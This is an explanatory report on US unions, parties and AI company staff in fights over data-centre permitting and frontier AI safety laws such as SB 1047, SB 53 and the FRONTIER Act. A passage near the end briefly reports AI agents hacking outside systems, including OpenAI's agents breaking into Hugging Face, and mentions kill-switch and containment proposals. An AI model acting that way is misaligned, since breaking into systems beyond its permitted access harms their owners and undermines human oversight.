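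North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 to train construction workers. In April it announced a labour agreement for the Stargate campus, a data-centre complex for Oracle and OpenAI in Michigan. Unions whose members build data centres have also led the fight against state and federal moratoria on them. According to Mills Rodrigo, AI companies give contracts to union labour and get political help in return.

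The AFL-CIO, to which the building trades belong, has been cautious. Its leaders have not sided with the roughly seven in ten Americans who oppose a data centre in their own area, which Mills Rodrigo attributes to divisions among its member unions. According to Stanciuc, the federation's president, Liz Shuler, has said that "data centers will be built". Stanciuc also reported in late October that the federation was writing its own AI bill.

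Shuler treats data centre construction as settled, so the open question is how employers may use AI. A bill on that question would suit a divided federation, because electricians and typists can both want a person to decide whom the company fires. On this reading, the gains from data centres have taken limits on construction off the labour movement's agenda but left workplace AI rules on it.

### What the permitting law does

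The unions' most public disagreement was over the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). It changes how the federal government approves energy and infrastructure projects, including pipelines, power lines and power plants. Data centres are one of several uses.

The new law mainly changes the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. It narrows what those studies must cover, sets deadlines for them and makes approvals harder to challenge. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that opponents of an energy project now have 150 days to sue, down from five years. If an agency breaks NEPA's rules, a court can no longer halt the project for that reason alone while the agency corrects its mistake, according to a letter from the West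 Coast dockers' union.

The law allows developers to build data centres on public land, according to the dockers' letter. Three Democratic senators proposed an amendment to forbid this on national forest and Interior Department land, but the final text did not include it. According to One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (2026), the law also aims to stop new AI data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills. Higher bills are one of the main complaints of people who live near data centres.

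Opponents think the protection is weak. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) calls it "token" and the whole law a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. In *Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab* (2026), 185 organisations argued that the bill would make it more profitable to run data centres on gas plants built beside them. They cited an estimate that developers' planned gas power for data centres had grown from about 4 gigawatts in early 2024 to more than 189.

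The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 in November. The House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, and President Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). House Republicans voted 202 to 11 for the bill and Democrats voted 165 to 46 against it, according to Incumbent's *H.R. 2347, as amended (Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026)* (2026). Had 37 of the 46 Democrats who supported the bill voted against it, it would have failed by one vote.

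The roll call does not record motives, so it cannot show whether the building trades won those Democratic votes. Some Democrats wanted the law for other reasons. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of its four authors, hoped it would speed up renewable energy, according to *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026). The House Democratic leaders who voted against it gave reasons that had little to do with AI. *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (CBS News, 2026) reports that they objected to the damage to NEPA, tribal sovereignty and judicial review, and to the lack of any guarantee that the administration would approve low-carbon projects.

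### Whether a union's stake predicts its position

Construction unions gave jobs as their main reason. Brent Booker, president of the 540,000-member labourers' union, LIUNA, said any such bill should be judged by whether it would bring "good union jobs, with prevailing wages and robust apprenticeship opportunities" (LIUNA, 2026). (A prevailing wage is the going local rate for a trade.) He said members had lost tens of thousands of jobs because officials had delayed or cancelled projects. The International Brotherhood of Boilermakers' *Permitting Reform Vote Is TODAY* (2026), an appeal to members on the morning of the House vote, listed the gas and nuclear plants, refineries and carbon-capture projects they could expect to build.

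Neither union mentioned data centres or AI in these passages. Their members would gain from a new gas plant whether it supplied a data centre or a town, so the unions' support for the law is not the same as support for AI.

The dockers' union opposed the bill, although it said it valued an efficient permitting process. Its letter to members of the House (ILWU 2026) warned that the bill would make "building future projects easier and accountability harder". The letter focused on shorter reviews, the loss of legal remedies, and the effects of data centres on water supplies and energy costs. It did not mention AI's effect on jobs, although dockers have fought over automation for more than sixty years.

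The flight attendants' union joined them a day later. *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026), published on a website that campaigns on climate policy, reproduces both letters. Sara Nelson, the union's president, wrote that the bill's biggest supporters included "the fossil fuel industry, the AI lobby, and the president". She wanted national minimum standards for jobs and the environment, and local negotiations in which residents and workers could claim a share of the benefits. She said voters supported good union jobs but distrusted AI companies.

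Johnson adds that the nurses' union, the National Education Association (NEA) and several public-employee unions also opposed the bill. He quotes no reasons from them, but he argues that the law threatens tens of thousands of federal jobs. The NEA, the larger of the two national teachers' unions, had already published *Why Are Data Centers Being Built So Close to Public Schools?* (Walker, 2026), which reported educators' fears that data centres would disrupt pupils' learning and that tax breaks for technology companies would take money from schools.

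The table compares each union's likely material stake with its position. The stakes are rough judgements.

| Union | Likely stake in the law | Position | Does the stake predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labourers and boilermakers | More construction work | Support | Yes |
| Electricians (IBEW) | More construction work, but close ties to utilities | No endorsement by 7 October | Only in part |
| Public-employee unions | Possible loss of federal jobs | Oppose | Yes |
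| Teachers (NEA) | Possible loss of school funding to tax breaks | Oppose | Partly, since the law does not set local taxes |
| Dockers | Little that is direct | Oppose | No |
| Flight attendants | Little that is direct | Oppose | No |
| Nurses | Little that is direct | Oppose | No |

Electricians have gained more from data centres than almost anyone, but their union may have reason to be cautious. Heatmap News' *The Crucial Hardhat Union That Has Yet to Endorse the Permitting Bill* (2026) was evidently about the IBEW, and described the missing union as one that tends to align with utilities. The IBEW also represents people who work for power companies. A utility might lose business if data centres generate their own electricity, which would give the union a reason to hesitate over the bill. That is a guess about its motives, but the IBEW's membership shows that one union can represent workers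 on both sides of the issue.

A union's material stake predicts its position well when the stake is large but hardly at all when it is small. Dockers and flight attendants lost nothing by opposing the bill, so their leaders were free to act on their views about communities, the environment and corporate power. Similarly, workers who keep their jobs may defend AI if their income plainly depends on it, while the many who gain only a little may act on their political views instead.

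In their letters, the dockers and flight attendants object to data centres over land, water, energy and local control. None of this evidence shows that fear of losing work to AI drove the opposition.

### Training deals, a call for unity and pensions

Some unions outside construction also cooperate with AI companies. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the NEA's smaller rival, works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train schoolteachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at the event where Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill for a national moratorium on data centres, but she said last summer that her union did not support a moratorium, according to Mills Rodrigo. Teachers in the two unions do the same job and encounter the same software, so their stake in AI cannot explain why the AFT chose to work with the companies while the NEA published complaints about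 their data centres. But the two choices are compatible, since a teacher can want AI training and still oppose a data centre beside her school.

Training is easy to agree on because it restricts nobody. The AFT's programme helps teachers use AI companies' products better, and the building trades' partnership supplies workers to build the companies' data centres, but neither commits a company to limit what its systems do.

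In August, Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of Local 26, wrote in the *New York Times* that people who want to keep using streaming, online banking and chatbots should support data centres. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), replied in the *Guardian* in September that unions must unite against building them because of the technology they make possible. OPEIU's members do the kind of work AI is most likely to take over.

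Turner's argument is strongest if a moratorium would slow AI. Suppose it costs 2,000 building workers $30,000 each, or $60 million in all, and saves a million office workers $100 each, or $100 million. Together, workers are $40 million better off, but electricians are unlikely to give up $30,000 each so that office workers can keep $100 each. The federation would have to compensate the building workers, and it has no obvious way to collect the money. If the developers moved to another state, the building workers would lose their $60 million and the office workers would gain nothing. A local moratorium is therefore a costly way for unions to protect office jobs, and a national one would need the support of the unions it would hurt most.

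Pension savings could weaken opposition to AI even among workers who gain nothing from it at work. Mills Rodrigo points out that high valuations of AI companies are lifting the stock market, so union members' financial futures partly depend on AI's success, whatever they think of it. For example, a hypothetical worker with $200,000 in a pension account, 30 percent of it in AI-related shares, would lose $24,000 if those shares fell by 40 percent. An 8 percent raise on a $60,000 salary would take five years to bring in that much extra pay.

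This could apply to the twelve dismissed clerks as well as the eighteen adjusters, and it gives them a financial interest in AI that exposure scores do not measure. But few people know which shares their pension fund holds, and a worker with a traditional pension is owed a fixed income whatever the market does. It is also unclear whether safety rules would lower share prices, since a serious accident might lower them much more. The labourers, dockers and flight attendants did not mention pensions in their statements on the permitting bill. This influence is plausible, but so far it has had no visible effect on what unions do.

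### Defeat at the ballot box and victory in Congress

On 3 November, four weeks before the House vote, voters backed limits on data centres in nearly every measure on the subject, although the unions whose members build them had spent much of the year fighting such limits. Gains concentrated among their members gave those unions organisation and money, but each member still had only one vote in a referendum.

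Congress then passed a law that the same unions wanted. Olson's theory would predict this contrast, but the law had other powerful backers, including the president and the energy industry, and might well have passed without the unions.

Opponents of the law interpret the November results differently. AI Now wrote that voters had rejected the AI build-out. Nelson thinks they demanded a say in what companies build near them. This weaker claim fits the exit polls better, since most Republican opponents of data centres still voted for Republicans. Mills Rodrigo sees political momentum in the results, but thinks the labour movement cannot use it unless its unions agree or its leaders defy some of the most powerful unions.

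The new law probably leaves most of those local limits in place. Many disputes over data centres concern local zoning, while NEPA applies to projects that need a federal decision, such as a permit or the use of federal land. AI Now argues that the law still overrides some of the few powers that states, tribes and local governments have. The 185 organisations gave the Clean Water Act as an example, because it lets states and tribes hold up projects that threaten their water.

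### Which parties speak for which workers

Parties can also take up workers' concerns about AI, with or without union pressure. Across 33 countries, Chueri and Törnberg found that politicians who talk about AI and work mostly want to promote AI, though some parties disagree.

Chueri and Törnberg collected speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in lower houses and single-chamber parliaments. They used search terms in many languages to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI. They then had a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, classify each one in its original language, with the speaker's party withheld, and kept the 5,317 that linked AI to work. The model also recorded whether each speaker described a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and up to two proposed responses. The researchers compared seven families of parties, adjusting for country and year.

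A human coder checked 538 of the speeches and agreed with the model 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. A second coder agreed 85.8 percent of the time on 190 speeches the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. The labels are reliable enough to show large differences between parties, but small differences are less certain.

| Party family | How speakers describe AI's effect on work | Most common response |
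|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About nine in ten speeches mention a threat, fewer than one in three an opportunity | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | Threat more often than opportunity | Regulation and promotion about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Investment and help with adoption |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right | 80 to 86 percent mention an opportunity, about a third a threat | Investment and help with adoption |

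Several studies of robots and computers found that workers threatened by technology are more likely to vote for radical-right parties, yet these parties' members of parliament praise AI in much the same terms as conservatives do. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that talk of national competition and falling behind fits the parties' usual language better than talk of workplace protection does. Workers who vote for the radical right because they fear for their jobs would therefore help elect politicians who mostly want faster adoption.

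Social democrats, the traditional allies of unions, are divided. Those who describe AI as a threat generally want regulation, and those who describe it as an opportunity overwhelmingly want investment. Overall, much like the AFL-CIO on data centres, they accept the change and try to manage its effects. Rueda's theory that social democrats side with secure workers could explain this position, though the study does not test it.

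Politicians pay most attention to displaced workers. Lost jobs and incomes make up 53 percent of what they say about threats, and control over people at work makes up 20 percent. But the largest share of their calls for regulation, 36 percent, concerns copyright and protection for the media and creative industries, and another 27 percent concerns safeguards against job loss. Only 13 percent concerns software that manages workers, platform work and human oversight, which is about 3 percent of all the responses politicians proposed. Yet monitoring and automated decisions are what most directly affect workers who keep their jobs.

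Creative workers may do well because, unlike young people whom firms never hire, they already have unions, famous members and a familiar legal remedy in copyright. Speakers' worries about AI and work fall into four topics (lost jobs and incomes, control at work, gaps in skills, and falling behind other countries), and none is specifically about getting a first job. Some speeches on skills or job losses must be about these young people, but no party family has taken up their cause.

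Most parties were already promoting AI between 2023 and early 2026, when payroll studies found almost no raises from it. Business interests, competition with other countries and hopes for growth probably drove this support, since there was not yet a large group of satisfied workers to influence the parties. If workers who keep their jobs do come to oppose regulation, most politicians will already agree with them, while workers who want restrictions will find few parties outside the left to represent them.

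However, speeches in national parliaments are an incomplete guide to regulation. The United States was among the countries where speakers were most inclined to present AI as an opportunity, yet California and New York regulated AI or its data centres during the same period or soon after. Being in government also seems to change what parties say. Chueri and Törnberg found that, even after adjusting for party family, governing parties were more likely to promote AI and opposition parties more likely to call for limits. A party that campaigns for workplace AI rules may therefore want them less once it is responsible for the economy.

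## Who supports and opposes frontier-safety laws

Frontier-safety laws impose no direct costs on electricians, teachers or insurance adjusters, and divisions over jobs do not seem to carry over to these laws. Across four bills since 2024, there is little sign that unions that disagree about data centres also disagree about the laws, or that workers who gain from AI oppose them.

### Four bills and their coalitions

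California's SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, was the most demanding of the four. According to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), it would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut the model down and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, saying the matter was urgent but rules had to rest on evidence and keep up with the technology.

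Wiener's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is mainly a disclosure law and sets no safety standard. New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047, but Governor Hochul negotiated it down to something like SB 53 before she signed it in December 2025. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set national rules.

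The table lists prominent groups on each side and is not complete. The SB 53 row comes from legislative analyses, and the other rows come mostly from the groups' own letters and statements.

| Bill | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Safety and economic-justice groups, including Encode Justice and the Economic Security Project; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; more than 100 current and former AI company staff | OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the California Chamber of Commerce |
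| SB 53 (California, signed 2025) | Encode, Secure AI Project, Future of Life Institute; the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU, ironworkers; Anthropic | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress |
| RAISE Act (New York, signed 2025) | Encode and other safety groups; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version | Andreessen Horowitz, technology trade groups |
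| Great American AI Act (federal draft, 2026) | Its six House sponsors, three from each party; the Alliance for Secure AI backed the audits but not the preemption | AFL-CIO, teachers' and flight attendants' unions; Americans for Responsible Innovation, Tech Oversight Project; the industry group NetChoice objected to the audits |

The Senate analysis of SB 53 lists 48 supporters and eight opponents. Three of the supporters are unions or union federations, and one represents ironworkers. Ironworkers put up the steel frames of large buildings and have as much to gain from data centres as most building trades, yet they backed the same safety law as SEIU, many of whose members work in hospitals and public offices. The split over data centres did not extend to SB 53, probably because the law does not stop anyone from building them.

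All eight opponents are business or technology associations, and none represents workers who use AI and like it. This may be because gains from AI at work give people no reason to oppose a law on AI developers, or because satisfied workers dislike the law but have no organisation to oppose it for them.

The Economic Security Project, best known for campaigning for guaranteed income, also supports frontier-safety laws. It helped sponsor SB 1047, and its Californian arm co-sponsored SB 53. At a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, its director testified alongside a student-founded safety group, and Wiener warned against repeating the long delay in regulating data privacy and social media.

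Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. A year earlier, Anthropic had written only that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs.

### Audits in return for preemption

The draft Great American AI Act would have given safety advocates independent audits of every large AI developer in the country. California's SB 53 once required such audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). In exchange for the audits, the federal draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years.

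According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, and a safety report before each new frontier model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license private auditors to look for serious hazards, and developers would have to report any the auditors found. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that there would be two audits a year. IAPP's *A view from DC* traces the idea to Illinois, whose legislature had just passed a frontier bill with outside audits.

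The Examiner reports a penalty of $1 million per violation, while Roll Call reports up to $1 million per day. A month-long breach would therefore bring a fine of $1 million by the first account and up to about $30 million by the second. Even the larger fine would be only 6 percent of the smallest covered company's revenue.

The preemption clause would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. According to a document from Trahan's office quoted by Roll Call, it would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The document also says the bill would have "federalized" the frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general still able to enforce the national standards. The Examiner, however, reports that the bill would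 not have overridden the Illinois law.

On its face, the clause spared the laws unions care about most, those regulating how AI is used, such as California's ban on firing workers by algorithm alone. Unions still objected. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, said she would applaud serious regulation of dangerous AI but opposed preempting state authority over its "development and implementation", according to MeriTalk. In the AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, Randi Weingarten and Sara Nelson, who lead the teachers' and flight attendants' unions, said "Hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry.

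The AFT's training partnership with AI companies did not make it any friendlier to a bill it thought those companies would like.

Unions had some practical reasons for caution. The line between AI development and use is blurry. If a state required the maker of hiring software to test it for bias before selling it, a court would have to decide whether the rule governed development or use, and an employer might rely on the unlawful tool for years meanwhile. The training-data law also matters to screenwriters and voice actors because it helps them learn whether a company has used their work. This is my reading of their interests, as neither union leader mentioned that law.

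The unions had also opposed preemption for a year and did not want to accept it in a new form. The AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to senators in June 2025 against a ban on state AI rules, citing surveillance, algorithmic firing and deepfakes. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. When the idea returned in November as a possible addition to the annual defence bill, the AFL-CIO called it outrageous. In *Labor Letter Oppose AI Preemption in the NDAA* (2025), the teachers' union, the transport workers' union and the advocacy group Working Partnerships USA gave lost dock jobs, wage manipulation and unsafe driverless vehicles as reasons to keep state powers. They did not mention engineered pandemics or loss of control, the dangers that frontier-safety laws address.

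Safety groups reached the same position for other reasons. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. The largest developers sell one model nationwide, so a strict rule in one big state can change what everybody gets. A three-year pause would have removed that influence while AI was advancing quickly. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the bill's focus on catastrophe and supported the auditors, but thought it did too little to justify blocking state laws.

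Enforcement was another weak point. According to the Examiner, the federal government could have taken over any state's lawsuit by filing its own. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that it would have the staff to pursue violations. An administration that does not take the danger seriously might run the audits half-heartedly, and states could do nothing about development in the meantime.

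A reasonable person could still have taken the deal, because audits would have reached every large developer at once, including any in states that would never pass a law, and the preemption would have expired. Whether it was a good deal depends mostly on what one expects the states would otherwise have passed in those three years. Between 2024 and 2026, California and New York passed laws without mandatory audits, and Illinois lawmakers passed one with them, a modest but improving record.

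In July the sponsors introduced the frontier part of the draft on its own as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes a bill with independent audits, incident reports and a "uniform national standard" on catastrophic risk. That standard sounds narrower than a ban on all state laws about AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more favorable to the bill than Carson had been to the draft. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer endorsed parts of the bill, the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

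Congress did not act on it before the election. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the bills had reached the House floor.

### AI company staff who want stronger rules

Some employees of AI companies have campaigned for rules that could cost them a great deal. If gaining from AI makes workers less willing to regulate it, the effect should be strongest at these companies, where staff earn more from AI than almost anyone else and know where the money comes from. Many also own shares in their employer.

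In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a public letter urging Newsom to sign SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so signatories who still worked at those companies were contradicting their employers. Two years later, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026).

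Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that within a week of several employees of the two companies going public, members of both parties had started new efforts to regulate AI. Older bills also gained attention in that week, including one that would require a human-operated "kill switch". Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems.

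Hawley and Blumenthal cited recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside systems, so the staff were not the only cause. In August, Kelley (2026) had already reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor wanted to add containment rules after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A researcher who backs strict rules may be giving up more than an adjuster could gain from AI. Suppose she owns $5 million of her employer's shares and a new law would lower their value by 2 percent. She would lose $100,000, about as much as an adjuster earning $60,000 would gain from an 8 percent raise over 21 years. Her support could still be self-interested in a broad sense, because she might accept that loss if she believes the law would cut her own chance of dying in an AI disaster by one percentage point.

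So large, visible gains from AI do not by themselves turn people against regulating it. The staff are not good evidence for much more than that, because they are a highly selected group. Many were already worried about AI when they joined their companies, and some took jobs on safety teams for that reason. The adjuster, by contrast, did not go into insurance because of her views on advanced software. A researcher who wanted strict rules before she was hired, and wants them slightly less after four years of share grants, would still sign the letter, so her signature would not show that the money had changed her views.

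Signatures also don't show what people who didn't sign think. If the companies had 10,000 technical staff, a hundred signatures would be 1 percent. The other 99 percent might disagree, or might agree but fear for their jobs. SB 53's whistleblower protection is limited to employees responsible for assessing or managing safety risks, and legislators removed contractors from it. Resignations make the remaining staff look more content, because people who leave in protest are no longer counted.

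A proper test would ask all employees the same questions when they join and again after their shares have risen. It would compare people who joined just before a large increase in the company's value with those who joined just after.

### Money on both sides

Companies and investors who gain from AI are divided too. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and favours a single national framework over state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which Carson helps lead and which supports AI safeguards.

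Bores's failed run for Congress does not prove that the money worked, since candidates lose for many reasons. The spending does show that AI companies can take different positions on AI law. Anthropic may believe what it says about risk, expect rules to hurt careless rivals more, or both. OpenAI supported federal audits when the proposed bill also promised a uniform national standard, which would spare it from following several states' rules.

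Safety groups also spend money. In the week Trahan released the draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Unions and their allies say the other side spends far more. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) says the AI industry, venture capitalists and lobbyists spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a year pressing Congress to block state laws, though that figure comes from one side of the dispute.

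Few workers who have kept their jobs take part in fights over these laws, as Olson's theory would predict. If the gains from AI weaken frontier-safety law, they are more likely to do so through the companies' shareholders and executives than through office workers.

### Whether job concerns help safety law

Some advocates think that safety laws need workers' support. Most voters support safety standards in polls but care much more about their income, so a campaign about jobs could give them a reason to act. Unions have members in every district and experienced lobbyists, while most safety groups have a small staff and a mailing list. Workers also have a direct interest in knowing what powerful systems can do, since a model that could cause a disaster may well be able to replace them.

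The opposing view is that combining the issues would make a safety law even harder to pass. A law like SB 53 applies to a few developers, while a rule on AI in hiring applies to every supermarket and hospital that uses such software, and their trade associations would oppose the bill. A combined bill might also cover data centres and divide the unions. In the final negotiations, legislators might keep the popular job provisions and drop the audits, which few voters would miss.

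Adding workplace rules to a safety bill can help it pass if enough of the members who want only safety rules still vote for it. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 30 want both safety rules and workplace rules, 15 want only safety rules, 15 want only workplace rules and 40 want neither. A safety bill alone gets 45 votes and fails. A combined bill keeps the 30 and gains the 15 who want only workplace rules, so it passes only if at least six of the members who want only safety rules accept the workplace rules.

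In the California Senate, a frontier-safety bill and a bill on firing by algorithm received similar numbers of votes. The Senate approved the final version of SB 53, the frontier-safety bill, by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025) and passed the No Robo Bosses Act by 29 to 9 (California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, 2026). Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so party probably explains most of both results, and combining the bills would have changed little.

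SB 53 lost votes after legislators added duties for developers, and no workplace rule was involved. The Senate had passed an early version 37 to 0, when the bill contained little beyond whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

Labour did not weaken SB 53's safety provisions either. The Assembly analysis says legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and the opponents were business groups. Legislators dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made companies' assessments of internally used models confidential and barred local governments from regulating frontier models. Unions got only three of the 14 seats on the body that plans CalCompute, and nothing suggests that anyone gave up the audits in exchange.

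But the legislature had also passed SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, so SB 53 doesn't show that unions supplied missing votes. SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, Anthropic moved to full support, and an expert group that Newsom had convened recommended most of what SB 53 contains. Any of these could have won his signature without the unions.

The case for an alliance is stronger when the aim is to stop something. Unions, safety groups and children's advocates could all oppose preemption without agreeing on a rule to replace it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed the Economic Policy Institute's letter, which is almost entirely about workers and calls for federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling". No building-trades union signed it separately, though several belong to the AFL-CIO, which did. The near-unanimous Senate vote in 2025 shows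 that the alliance had plenty of Republican help, so its own contribution is hard to judge. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the preemption fight was still going on in late November 2026.

Congress provides better evidence for keeping workplace rules separate from frontier-safety rules. The Great American AI Act combined frontier safety with sections on the workforce, education and cybersecurity, and industry, labour and consumer groups opposed it. OpenAI at least partly supported its narrower successor, and one of the draft's main critics responded to it more favourably. However, the draft's workforce section mainly set up a research hub on AI and employment, which would not have threatened employers. The dispute was over preemption and audits, so Congress has not really tested a bill that combines strong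 workplace rules with strong safety rules.

Adding a ban on replacing workers to a frontier-safety bill would put Republican support at risk. The FRONTIER Act's three Republican sponsors present it as a limited measure that spares small firms, and one of them, Scott Franklin of Florida, praised it for avoiding "unnecessary federal red tape". Such a ban would probably lose his support. A lighter provision might keep some Republicans, since Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has worked with a Democrat on a bill that would make companies report layoffs caused by AI.

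Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), but most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. In September, President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. He has less reason to call job losses a hoax, because voters can see them, and a bill covering both jobs and safety would give him a harder choice than one covering safety alone. It would also give senators who want only audits more to object to.
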